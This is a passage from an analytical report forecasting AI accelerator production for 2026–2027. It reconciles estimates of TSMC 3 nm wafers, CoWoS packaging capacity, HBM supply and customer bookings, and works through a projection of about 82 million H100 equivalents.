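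They also described packaging as tight but easing, which is harder to reconcile with later reports. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of both logic and packaging. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported that customers might soon pay considerably more for packaging, although TSMC had not confirmed this.

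Logic and packaging can both be short at the same time because TSMC plans them together. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it cannot make. When TSMC decided to add 20,000 3 nm wafers a month for Rubin, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of CoWoS packaging capacity from 100,000 wafers a month to at least 120,000–130,000, according to iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*. A forecast should therefore link the two limits, since packaging expansion may also slow if TSMC's 3 nm expansion is late.

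### Why reported CoWoS figures differ

Published figures for CoWoS capacity in 2026 range from 88,000 to nearly 200,000 wafers a month. The lowest come from older forecasts. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported 90,000 for the end of 2026, and a 2025 DIGITIMES forecast put it at 88,000. TSMC has since raised its year-end target from 110,000 to over 130,000, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026).

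Other differences come from what each figure counts. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives 120,000–140,000 for TSMC alone and nearly 200,000 including subcontractors. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts TSMC at 130,000 by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028.

| Source | Date | 2026 | 2027 or later | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
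| TrendForce | December 2024 | 90,000 a month | – | TSMC, year-end |
| DIGITIMES | 2025 | 88,000 a month | – | TSMC, year-end |
| DIGITIMES | 2025 | 1.313 million in the year | – | World, including similar processes |
| Zeng | March 2026 | 125,000 a month | – | TSMC's target |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | 90,000–110,000 a month | – | TSMC, year-end |
| TrendForce | June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 a month | Over 60% more by 2027 | TSMC |
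| TrendForce | June 2026 | Nearly 200,000 a month | – | TSMC and subcontractors |
| 东方财富网 | July 2026 | Over 130,000 a month | About 200,000 in 2027 | TSMC |
| AsiaAI.FYI | September 2026 | 130,000 a month | 260,000 by 2028 | TSMC |

The two DIGITIMES figures agree almost exactly, even though 1.313 million wafers a year works out to 109,000 a month rather than 88,000. DIGITIMES assigns 28% of the yearly total to similar processes at other companies, which leaves 945,000 wafers of CoWoS. It also expected TSMC's monthly capacity to grow by 26% during 2026, to 88,000, so the year would have started at about 70,000. The average of 70,000 and 88,000 is 79,000 a month, or about 948,000 wafers over the year.

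TSMC's public guidance is less specific. According to TrendForce, the company expects CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Five years of 80% growth multiplies capacity by about 19, so reaching 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 would require a 2022 capacity of about 10,600. That is plausible, since estimates for the end of 2023 are 13,000–16,000. The guidance is also consistent with a higher figure, because 90% annual growth from the same start would reach about 260,000.

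### Supply in 2026 and 2027

The table below converts the latest estimates into yearly totals.

| Input | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 3 nm wafers | 1.3 million | 1.8 million | 2.0–2.4 million |
| AI's share of those wafers | – | Just under 60% | 86% |
| TSMC CoWoS wafers | 645,000 | 1.2 million | 1.8–2.3 million |
| HBM | 2.3 billion GB | 4.3 billion GB | Up to 6.5 billion GB |

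The 2026 figure for 3 nm wafers is based on TSMC's capacity rising steadily from about 133,000 a month in late 2025 to 165,000, Zeng's figure, by the end of 2026. IFP gives a wider range of 140,000–200,000 a month for the end of the year, which would put the 2026 total between about 1.6 and 2.0 million wafers. The 2027 range is based on an average of 165,000–200,000 a month. AI would get about 1.1 million 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 1.7–2.1 million in 2027. More of that increase would come from AI's larger share of the wafers than from TSMC's new capacity.

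The CoWoS figure for 2026 is based on steady growth from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month. Steady growth to 200,000 a month by the end of 2027 would give 1.98 million wafers for that year. 东方财富网 also reports an optimistic market estimate of 240,000–260,000 a month, which would raise the 2027 total to about 2.3 million.

Growth in 2027 may come late in the year, though. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, that TSMC had not yet divided its orders among equipment makers, which need at least seven to nine months to deliver. Equipment ordered in August would arrive between March and May 2027 at the earliest. If capacity stayed at 130,000 wafers a month through April and then rose steadily to 200,000 by the end of the year, the 2027 total would be 1.84 million wafers.

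The eight-week lag further reduces the supply for chips sold in calendar 2027, to about 1.7 million CoWoS wafers with the late start, 1.85 million with steady growth to 200,000 a month and 2.1 million in the optimistic case.

HBM is hardest to project because dollar figures mix volume with price. A 20% price rise would grow the market by 20% without adding any memory, so gigabytes are a safer unit for 2026 and 2027. The 2025 figure in the table is the $35 billion market divided by $15 per gigabyte. For 2026, Chiam and colleagues put 27,690 million gigabits at nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, which implies total demand of about 4.3 billion gigabytes. Supply is probably no higher, because all three makers have sold out their 2026 production.

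HBM supply in 2027 will probably be below 6.5 billion gigabytes. That is about how much the industry would make if all of it expanded as fast as Samsung, which plans to increase its HBM capacity by nearly 50% by the end of 2026. But Samsung has only about a fifth of the market, and IFP does not expect new SK Hynix and Micron factories to reach mass production until at least 2027. The newer HBM4 also needs more wafer area per gigabyte. Chiam and colleagues expect it to use nearly four times as much as standard memory, while ordinary HBM uses about three times as much.

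Ordinary memory has become about as profitable as HBM, so memory makers have less reason than before to devote wafers to HBM. Accelerator designers may have to offer higher prices to get more of it. Counting HBM only in total gigabytes can also obscure a shortage of one type. A Rubin needs HBM4 and a Blackwell needs HBM3E, so a surplus of one type cannot directly make up for a shortage of the other, even though the two share some production equipment.

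### Chips that bypass TSMC's packaging lines

A ceiling based only on TSMC's CoWoS capacity leaves out accelerators that other companies package. Nvidia, for example, has used the American company Amkor to package H200s intended for China. According to AsiaAI.FYI, Nvidia and large cloud companies are also looking to Amkor and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, for more capacity.

TrendForce estimates subcontractors' capacity at 50,000–60,000 wafers a month, which would raise a 130,000-wafer ceiling by about 40%. However, adding the two can count some packages twice. In the first main stage of CoWoS, the manufacturer joins the dies and memory to the wiring layer. In the second, it mounts the result on a base. Zeng reports that ASE, the largest packaging subcontractor, has grown mainly by taking over the second stage and some testing from TSMC, with complete packaging to come later. If TSMC does the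 first stage and ASE the second, the package still uses TSMC's scarce capacity.

Not all of the subcontractors' capacity is available to the four designers either. DIGITIMES includes SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company with orders from Huawei, in its worldwide total. It also estimated that only about 8% of high-end accelerators would use these similar processes in 2025. A forecast can reasonably use TSMC's capacity as the base case and add subcontractors only where there is evidence that they package a particular chip from start to finish.

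Intel's EMIB process is another alternative to CoWoS. It connects neighboring dies with small silicon bridges in the package's base instead of one large wiring layer. Chiam and colleagues report that both Trainium and TPU designs are adopting it to different degrees. TrendForce has reported that Intel planned to expand capacity for EMIB-T, a newer version, to 150% of its level at the time. That percentage can't be converted into a number of chips without a starting volume.

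Forecasters can allow for EMIB by leaving the chips that use it out of the CoWoS calculation. If a fifth of the 6.4 million TPUs in the middle case for 2027 used EMIB, that would free about 80,000 CoWoS wafers, or 4% of a 2-million-wafer supply, assuming 16 packages per wafer and a 97% packaging yield. Those TPUs would still need 3 nm wafers and HBM, so EMIB wouldn't help if either was the limiting input.

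TSMC is also developing CoPoS, which replaces round wafers with rectangular panels to fit more large packages. TrendForce reports pilot production in mid-2027 and full-scale production in 2028 or 2029, with Nvidia's Feynman expected to be the first major user. CoPoS should therefore add almost nothing to 2027 supply. Forecasts for later years will need to count packages per panel separately, because a panel and a wafer hold different numbers of packages.

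## Removing double counts and filling gaps

The biggest danger in adding up the four vendors' roadmaps is that they may depend on the same future wafers. Each company knows only its own orders, and a customer that fears a shortage may order more than it expects to use.

To check for this problem, analysts estimate how many CoWoS wafers each customer has booked for a given year. These bookings are not public. According to a note under one of Morgan Stanley's tables, the bank's figures come from checks with Asian suppliers, not from its analysts who cover the American chip companies.

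### Bookings by customer

Most of the 2027 CoWoS booking figures in several articles trace back to Morgan Stanley, so averaging the articles would count the same estimate more than once. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives 530,000 wafers for AMD and 1.2 million for Nvidia, out of about 2.7 million for the whole industry, but doesn't name an analyst. 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？* attributes the same Nvidia figure and nearly the same total to Morgan Stanley. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) also credits the bank with the forecast that AMD's share will rise.

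The bank had cut its AMD figure to 345,000 by September 2026, according to 金融界's *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”，预计2028年AI半导体资本开支继续“超车”，2.5D封装产能再增50%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the bank's report. The table uses the September figures. The table's last column leaves out server processors and Nvidia's network chips, as explained below.

| Customer | Wafers, 2026 | Wafers, 2027 | 2027 without known processors and network chips |
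|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780,000 | 1,222,000 | 910,000 |
| Broadcom | 300,000 | 484,000 | 484,000 |
| AMD | 130,000 | 345,000 | 135,000 |
| MediaTek | 40,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Marvell | 26,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| All others | 118,000 | 188,000 | 188,000 |
| Total | 1,394,000 | 2,509,000 | 1,987,000 |

TSMC's estimated CoWoS capacity is about 1.2 million wafers in 2026 and 1.98 million in 2027. Total bookings exceed that capacity by 16% in 2026 and 27% in 2027.

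That doesn't prove TSMC has promised the same wafers twice, because the bookings cover other packaging companies too. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reported a Morgan Stanley forecast in which TSMC would package only 510,000 of Nvidia's 595,000 wafers for 2026. For 2027, the bank expects TSMC, its subcontractors and Intel to have an average capacity of 250,000 wafers a month, or 3 million for the year, which would be enough to cover the bookings.

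Many of the wafers outside TSMC will probably carry server processors. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that TSMC's CoWoS lines are full and that it is prioritizing AI accelerators, so orders for server processors are moving to ASE, SPIL and Amkor. The last column of the table is therefore a better comparison for TSMC's capacity. The 1.99 million wafers there nearly match TSMC's 1.98 million. The same adjustment for 2026 gives 1.21 million wafers, against a capacity of 1.2 million.

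The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Morgan Stanley uses the same capacity figures for TSMC and may have fitted its booking estimates to them. Its 910,000 figure for Nvidia also comes from a June report, while the other figures are from September. The match leaves no slack, so if TSMC's new lines start late and capacity reaches only 1.84 million wafers, accelerator customers will have booked 8% too much. A forecaster should then scale every vendor's volume down by the same percentage, unless there is evidence that one customer has priority.

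Booking estimates also change a lot before the year begins. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected total demand of one million wafers in 2026, and its latest figure is 39% higher. Its estimates of Nvidia's 2026 wafers have ranged from 595,000 to 875,000.

These revisions can also cause double counting. TSMC moves capacity between customers, and Chen reported in September that Amazon's Annapurna Labs had gained 3 nm wafers after sending more chip designs to TSMC. If a forecaster takes one customer's bookings from before such a change and another's from after it, the same wafers can appear under both. For example, combining AMD's older figure of 530,000 with everyone else's September figures would bring the 2027 total back to about 2.7 million. To avoid this, a forecaster should take all the rows from a single table with one date.

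### What the booked wafers will carry

Only part of AMD's increase is for accelerators. Venice, its next server processor, takes 210,000 of the 345,000 wafers in 2027, leaving about 135,000 for GPUs and other products. The older estimate had Venice taking 270,000 of 530,000 wafers, leaving 260,000, so a forecaster still using it would allow AMD nearly twice as many accelerators.

Venice may reduce the supply of AMD's GPUs. According to 金融界, AMD's packaging partners outside TSMC are increasing production more slowly than expected, so TSMC will have to use about 80,000 wafers for Venice. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to make 1.0–1.3 million MI450 and MI455 chips in 2027 from roughly 130,000 wafers, or eight to ten per wafer. At that rate, the 80,000 wafers could have carried about 700,000 more GPUs.

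That forecast is close to the 1.05 million MI400-series chips at the top of the earlier AMD range, which was based on power contracts. Some of the difference could be due to timing, since AMD will not sell the chips it packages in late 2027 until 2028.

Nvidia's GPUs will use about 910,000 wafers in 2027, according to Morgan Stanley's June report as quoted by Mujtaba (2026) in *AMD's EPYC Venice To Outpace NVIDIA's Vera CPUs With 6.75M Units*. Nvidia's other 300,000 or so wafers are for Vera processors and network switches. Mujtaba calls the 910,000 "units", which a reader could mistake for GPUs, but the number of GPUs is roughly ten times as high.

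It is hard to be more exact because nobody has published how many Rubin packages fit on a wafer. At the B200's 16 per wafer and a 97% packaging yield, 910,000 wafers would produce 14 million GPUs. At nine per wafer, about the same as AMD's new chips, they would produce 8.2 million, which happens to equal the middle case based on Nvidia's revenue. AMD's MI455X carries 50% more memory than Rubin and probably has a larger package, so Rubin's figure is probably between nine and 16. The booked wafers could therefore produce more Nvidia GPUs than the middle case, so they give no reason to lower it.

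Broadcom's 484,000 wafers are for several customers' chips, including Google's TPUs, Meta's accelerators and OpenAI's first chip, and for Broadcom's own network switches. If all the wafers were used for TPUs, at about 16 per wafer, they would yield 7.5 million TPUs. The middle case of 4.9 million Broadcom TPUs requires about 316,000 wafers, or 65% of Broadcom's wafers.

TPU wafers can appear under Broadcom, MediaTek or Google, depending on whether an analyst lists the company that ordered the wafer or the one that designed the chip's architecture. Epoch AI lists them under Google. A forecaster who adds Epoch AI's Google figure to an analyst's Broadcom figure counts most TPUs twice. Leaving out MediaTek now causes a large undercount, because its bookings rise from 40,000 wafers to 180,000. At 16 packages per wafer, that is 2.8 million chips, more than the 2.5 million in the high case for MediaTek's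 TPUs. At ten per wafer, it is 1.7 million, above the middle case of 1.5 million.

Some Google chips won't appear in CoWoS bookings. Google is developing a chip called Humufish with MediaTek, and Morgan Stanley expects Intel to package nearly three million of them by the end of 2028. It expects at least two million of those in 2028, so 2027 production should be below one million.

Amazon's wafers are also listed under several names. An undated Morgan Stanley table for 2026 lists 62,000 wafers for Annapurna and 26,000 for Alchip, both labeled as AWS, plus 17,000 for Marvell. Nearly half of Annapurna's wafers are at ASE and SPIL, so an estimate based only on TSMC's lines would miss them. Marvell's wafers are harder to assign because it has other customers besides Amazon. Its bookings rise to 90,000 wafers in 2027, enough for about 1.4 million chips at 16 per wafer. Counting all of Marvell's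 wafers as Trainium could nearly double the estimate of Trainium volume, while excluding them from the forecast could omit another company's accelerator.

Forecasters also disagree about who will package Trainium. Morgan Stanley lists Trainium3 and Trainium4 as main sources of demand for Intel's EMIB process. But DIGITIMES's *CoWoS吃緊不找三星英特爾？* (2026) reported on December 4 that a senior AWS chip executive was still relying on TSMC and other Taiwanese companies and urging them to expand faster. Until this is clearer, it is safest to keep Trainium in the CoWoS check and not add any chips for Intel's capacity, since adding both would count the same Trainium chips twice.

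### One chip under several companies

Amazon's planned Nvidia purchases are an example of a seller and a buyer announcing the same chips. Haranas quotes Garman saying on December 1 that AWS plans to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, which is almost certainly the plan Nvidia announced in August. Nvidia's revenue will include all of these chips, so adding a million a year to Nvidia's middle case of 8.2 million would overstate its output by 12%. Treating the August and December announcements as separate orders would double the error.

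The same mistake would be much larger if repeated for all the big buyers. Epoch AI cites estimates by the research firm Omdia that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle together bought about 1.2 million Nvidia AI chips in 2024. Nvidia sold roughly 2.7 million Hopper GPUs that year, so adding the five companies' purchases to Nvidia's sales would raise the count by 44%. Buyers' figures are still useful for checking a vendor's total or for separating a mixed fleet, as in the Trainium estimate.

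Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's cloud service runs mostly on computers that Nvidia has sold to other companies and then rented back. A forecaster who doesn't remove cloud revenue will therefore count these computers twice, once when Nvidia sells them and again when customers pay to use them.

Anthropic's computing power is the easiest to count twice, because it comes from several owners. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. Anthropic's million or more Trainium2 chips are part of the 1.4 million that Amazon had announced by February 2026. Adding the two Trainium2 figures would give 2.4 million chips by counting a million of them twice.

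Who owns and uses the chips is also changing. Epoch AI has so far assigned every TPU to Google, but plans to revisit this as Broadcom sells TPUs to Anthropic. SpaceX now rents some of its data center capacity to Anthropic and Google. A GPU there could be counted three times, in Nvidia's sales, SpaceX's fleet and Google's rented capacity, even though the four-vendor total includes Google only as a designer of TPUs.

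Power contracts are harder to sort out because they rarely list individual chips. Anthropic's reported 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity and the five gigawatts Tan later gave have the same tenant, supplier and starting year, so the later figure probably includes the earlier one. Counting both would add two million chips, using the earlier conversion of about 2.9 million TPUs for five gigawatts.

Anthropic's agreement for up to five gigawatts of Trainium covers current chips as well as future ones. Its million Trainium2s already account for about 0.9 gigawatts of IT power, so a forecast of new chips should subtract that amount. When two contracts have the same tenant, chip family and period, the forecaster should count only the larger one unless the companies have said the smaller one is additional.

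### Chips made in one year and sold in another

Unsold chips cause trouble because factory capacity and sales measure different events. It helps to keep two ledgers. The capacity ledger records a chip when it uses wafers, packaging and memory, and the sales ledger records it when the vendor delivers it. The two are connected by

packages produced = packages sold + increase in unsold packages

The last term has to be a number of chips, not their value in the accounts. When a company writes down inventory, the recorded value falls but the chips are still in the warehouse, so a forecaster who looks only at the dollar value could conclude that the company had sold them.

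For example, the 600,000–700,000 H20 chips that Nvidia wrote down in 2025 belong in the capacity ledger but not in the sales ledger, unless Nvidia later sold them. It had sold few by October 2025. H20 revenue in the preceding quarter was $50 million, or about 4,400 chips at Epoch AI's price. The capacity entry should be dated to when the chips used packaging and memory, rather than to the write-down. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished the chips between December 2024 and April 2025. If they used packaging and memory two months before they were finished, nearly half would have done so in the last quarter of 2024.

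AMD's MI308X is more complicated because AMD later sold some of the chips it had written down. AMD took an $800 million charge in the second quarter of 2025, then reversed $360 million of it in the fourth quarter after receiving export licenses. By value, it had sold about 45% of the batch. Epoch AI puts the whole batch in the capacity ledger for late 2024 and early 2025, when AMD made the chips. The sold part also belongs in the sales ledger for the fourth quarter of 2025.

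Estimating production by moving sales back eight weeks would count some MI308X chips twice. For every 100 chips in the batch, the write-down already accounts for all 100, and the later sales would add another 45. Epoch AI therefore leaves the fourth-quarter MI308X sales out of its capacity calculation.

The roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia held at the end of 2025 also belong in that year's capacity ledger. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished almost half of them in the third quarter and only 18% in the fourth, as production shifted to Blackwell. If Nvidia sells them in 2026 or 2027, they will enter that year's sales ledger but use no new capacity. If they went to China, they would also add to Nvidia's 2027 middle case, because the company's outlook excludes China.

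The same H200s can distort the count of newer chips. At Epoch AI's production cost figure of $3,480 each, they account for about $2.45 billion of the $8.8 billion of finished goods in Nvidia's January 2026 accounts. A forecaster who assumed that this money represented Blackwell chips would count about 325,000 that Nvidia never made.

AMD's inventory is even harder to convert because it includes server processors. The company had $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026. Epoch AI assumes accelerators made up 40% of that, with a range of 15–70%, so the unsold accelerators could be worth anywhere from about $375 million to $1.75 billion. Epoch AI leaves out AMD's unfinished chips because most of them would later appear in first-quarter sales and the model would count them twice.

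### Accelerators outside the four vendors

A four-vendor total understates world supply because it omits other accelerators, including Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, OpenAI's Jalapeño, Chinese chips and the products of start-ups. Some of these use the same TSMC lines as the four vendors, so a forecaster has to allow for them even when estimating supply from only Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

| Accelerator | Estimated 2027 volume | Basis | Uses TSMC's CoWoS lines? |
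|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 100,000–150,000 | About 5,000 wafers | Yes |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 230,000–750,000 | 15,000–30,000 wafers, or 1.3 gigawatts | Yes, in Broadcom's bookings |
| Meta MTIA | About 600,000 | One gigawatt deployed in 2027 | Yes, mostly in Broadcom's bookings |
| Start-ups and other small customers | About 230,000 | 15,000 wafers in 2026 | Partly |
| Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chips | Probably under 3.7 million | Share of accelerators packaged outside TSMC | Mostly no |

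The Maia estimate comes directly from Morgan Stanley. The bank's supplier checks show that an unnamed AI lab has booked 15,000–30,000 wafers through Broadcom. The lab is probably OpenAI, because Anthropic's five gigawatts of TPUs would need several times as many. At 16 chips per wafer, the booking would produce 230,000–470,000 chips. OpenAI would reach the higher figure of 750,000 if it deployed its full 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 and got as many chips per gigawatt as Anthropic does, but the wafers booked so far don't seem to be enough.

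Meta's figure uses the same conversion and is only as reliable as the assumption that Meta will deploy one of its planned three gigawatts in 2027. DIGITIMES lists Meta among the users of CoWoS-L, the version that Nvidia and AMD use for their GPUs, so the three companies compete for the same production lines. The estimate for small customers uses the 15,000 wafers that Morgan Stanley's undated table for 2026 does not assign to a named company, and assumes no growth. It excludes start-ups whose chips need neither HBM nor CoWoS.

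Excluding the Chinese chips, these accelerators total about 1.2–1.7 million packages, or 7–10% of the 17.3 million in the four vendors' middle cases. They would use roughly 75,000–105,000 CoWoS wafers. A forecaster should subtract those wafers from TSMC's capacity before testing the four-vendor total against it, but should not subtract Meta's and OpenAI's again after removing them from Broadcom's bookings.

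Chinese chips mostly affect the world total. US export rules prevent TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei and Cambricon, so their 2027 production should take little from the four vendors. Stockpiled foreign memory was made earlier, so it doesn't reduce 2027 supply either. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's volume by combining analysts' figures. Its evidence for Cambricon is better because the company's 2025 annual report gives the numbers of units produced and sold, which are the totals for the two ledgers.

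DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) gives a rough upper limit for the Chinese chips. It forecasts 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, which leaves 3.7 million for other packagers. That remainder probably covers Chinese chips, because DIGITIMES has included a Chinese packager with Huawei orders in its capacity figures, but it also includes any accelerators that Intel, ASE and Amkor package for American companies.

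Omissions can't explain the whole difference between DIGITIMES's 26 million and the four vendors' 17.3 million. Adding 1.7 million other accelerators on TSMC's lines and all 3.7 million chips from elsewhere brings the total to only 22.7 million, so DIGITIMES must expect more chips from the four vendors themselves. Its forecast for TPU servers suggests that much of the difference is in Google's volume.

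### Errors and corrections

| Error | Effect | How it shows | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several vendors' plans rely on the same wafers | Supply too high | Accelerator bookings exceed capacity | Use one dated table and scale volumes to capacity |
| Bookings include processors and switches | Supply too high | Bookings grow much faster than accelerator orders | Subtract their wafers before converting |
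| TPUs appear under Google and its design partners | Supply too high | Google and Broadcom both have a row | Count every TPU once, under Google |
| Buyers or tenants added to designers | Supply too high | Cloud fleets or AI labs appear beside chip vendors | Count by designer only |
| Overlapping power contracts | Supply too high | Same tenant, chip family and period | Keep the larger contract unless the second is additional |
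| Unsold chips left out of the capacity ledger | Factory use too low | Inventory rises or the vendor takes a write-down | Add the chips when they used factory capacity |
| Written-down chips counted again when sold | Factory use too high | The vendor reverses part of a write-down | Record the batch once for capacity and the later sale only in the sales ledger |
| Other accelerators on TSMC's lines ignored | Room for the four vendors too high | Wafers booked for Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI | Subtract their wafers from capacity |
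| Chinese accelerators ignored | World total too low | The total covers only American designers | Add them on a separate line |

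## A worked projection for 2027

The four vendors' middle estimates for 2027 add up to 17.3 million packages. To check whether the factories can make that many, a forecaster needs to know how much silicon, packaging and memory each 2027 chip uses. Some of those figures are published, and the rest have to be estimated.

### Parameters of the 2027 chips

Rubin matters most to the 2027 projection. According to valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, it keeps Blackwell's layout of two full-size computing dies and eight HBM stacks but moves the circuits for outside communication onto separate small dies. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* puts the package at four times the reticle size, up from 3.3 times for Blackwell. The reticle size, about 858 mm², is the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure.

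Scaling Blackwell's 16 packages per CoWoS wafer by area gives 13 for Rubin. The real number could be 12 or 14, because large rectangles leave gaps at the edge of a round wafer. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes this lost space as a growing limit on package size. Packaging failures should reduce supply only slightly. 华尔街见闻 reports that TSMC's yield is above 98% even on packages of 5.5 reticles, so the calculation below uses 97%.

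Trainium2 is a good guide to how many Trainium3s Amazon can get from each CoWoS wafer. Epoch AI's figures imply that Amazon used about 45,000 wafers for 1.2 million Trainium2s in 2025, or about 27 chips per wafer. Chiam and colleagues report that Trainium3's memory stacks have 12 layers instead of eight. That alone explains the increase in memory from 96 to 144 GB, so the number of stacks, and probably the size of the package, has stayed the same.

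Chiam and colleagues describe the same change for one version of TPU 8. If that version is the 8i and it has as many stacks as the TPU v7, it will have 288 GB of memory, up from the v7's 192 GB. The 8t seems to be smaller. 华尔街见闻 reports that MediaTek's 180,000 wafers for 2027 correspond to 3.6 million 8t chips, or 20 per wafer. That number per wafer would fit a package with six stacks and 216 GB.

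| Chip | Middle volume | H100e each | HBM (GB) | Good packages per CoWoS wafer | Packages per 3 nm wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 5.7 million | 8.84 | 288 | 12.6 (est.) | 6.4 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2.5 million | 2.53 | 288 | 15.5 | Uses no 3 nm wafers |
| AMD MI400 series | 0.7 million | 10.1 | 432 | 9 | 14 (est.) |
| Older AMD chips | 0.2 million | 2.53 | 288 | 15.5 (est.) | 14 (est.) |
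| TPUs from Broadcom | 4.9 million | 2.5 (est.) | 270 (est.) | 15.5 (est.) | 14 |
| TPU 8t from MediaTek | 1.5 million | 2.5 (est.) | 216 (est.) | 20 | 14 (est.) |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 1.6 million | 1.27 | 144 | 25 (est.) | 14 (est.) |
| Amazon Trainium4 | 0.2 million | 5.1 (est.) | 288 | 15.5 (est.) | 14 (est.) |

The projection counts each TPU as 2.5 H100e, the average implied by You's estimate of Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026. That may be low for 2027 because later chips should be faster. An average of 3 would add 3.2 million H100e to the total. The memory figure for Broadcom's TPUs assumes that about four million are 8i chips and the rest are v7s.

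The last column comes from Chiam and colleagues' estimate of how many extra Rubins or TPU v7s TSMC could make from wafers meant for smartphones. Applying the same rate of 14 to AMD's and Amazon's chips is an assumption. It is weakest for the MI400 series, which uses TSMC's newer 2 nm process for its computing dies and 3 nm only for its supporting dies.

The table leaves out Rubin Ultra because sources disagree about its design. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* describes four computing dies and 1 TB of memory per package. But TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that foundry planning still assumes two dies. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) adds that Nvidia is considering versions with less memory. The omission has little effect on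 the 2027 projection. If Nvidia sold 175,000 four-die packages instead of 350,000 Rubins, HBM use would rise by less than 2%. The total in H100e would also rise by less than 2% if 8-bit speed is half the 4-bit speed.

### What the plans would use

The following totals come from multiplying each chip's volume by its H100e to get compute, and dividing the volume by the number of packages per wafer to get wafers. The HBM column includes the 3% of memory lost in failed packages.

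| Vendor | Packages | H100e | 3 nm wafers | CoWoS wafers | HBM (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8.2 million | 56.7 million | 891,000 | 614,000 | 2.4 billion |
| AMD | 0.9 million | 7.6 million | 64,000 | 91,000 | 0.4 billion |
| Google | 6.4 million | 16.0 million | 457,000 | 391,000 | 1.7 billion |
| Amazon | 1.8 million | 3.1 million | 129,000 | 77,000 | 0.3 billion |
| Total | 17.3 million | 83.3 million | 1.54 million | 1.17 million | 4.8 billion |

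Nvidia makes fewer than half of the packages but provides 68% of the computing power. Google and Amazon together make 47% of the packages. Adding Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's chips raises custom chips' share to about 51%. This is close to JPMorgan's forecast of 54%, which 李 reports in *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU*.

The CoWoS column is harder to reconcile with outside evidence. Morgan Stanley's booking figures give Nvidia 910,000 wafers for GPUs, about 50% more than the table. AMD's and Amazon's bookings also exceed the table by about half or more, and MediaTek's are more than twice as high. Timing and precautionary orders may explain part of the gap. The middle volumes could also be too low, but that can't fully explain Nvidia's gap, because 910,000 wafers could carry 11.5 million GPUs. If 2.5 million of those were Blackwells and the other nine million were Rubins, the Rubins alone would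 need 1.4 million 3 nm wafers, nearly all that the four vendors together are likely to get.

### Comparing needs with supply

The supply figures below allow for the manufacturing lag and exclude what other customers use.

Assuming steady growth, moving the period ten weeks earlier lowers AI's supply of 3 nm wafers from 1.7–2.1 million to 1.56–1.85 million, with a midpoint of 1.71 million. Other companies' accelerators need about 100,000 of those wafers. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to make 5.75 million Vera processors in 2027. Half of them go into Rubin racks, which use one Vera for every two GPUs. The rest are stand-alone processors, which probably need another 100,000 wafers, assuming 30 Veras per wafer.

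The middle estimate of CoWoS supply, after the eight-week lag, is 1.85 million wafers. Other products could use up to 580,000 of these: 310,000 for Nvidia's processors and network chips, 80,000 for AMD's Venice, about 100,000 for Broadcom's switches and 90,000 for other accelerators.

The same lag reduces HBM supply from up to 6.5 billion GB to 6.1 billion GB. The calculation sets aside 10% for other users, which is Epoch AI's estimate of their share in 2025.

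| Input | Supply for 2027 sales | Other users | Left for the four vendors | Needed by the four vendors | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers | 1.71 million | 0.20 million | 1.51 million | 1.54 million | 102% |
| CoWoS wafers | 1.85 million | 0.58 million | 1.27 million | 1.17 million | 92% |
| HBM | 6.1 billion GB | 0.6 billion GB | 5.5 billion GB | 4.8 billion GB | 88% |

The plans slightly exceed the supply of 3 nm wafers. Cutting planned production of every 3 nm chip by 2% lowers the total to about 82 million H100e, the central estimate for 2027.

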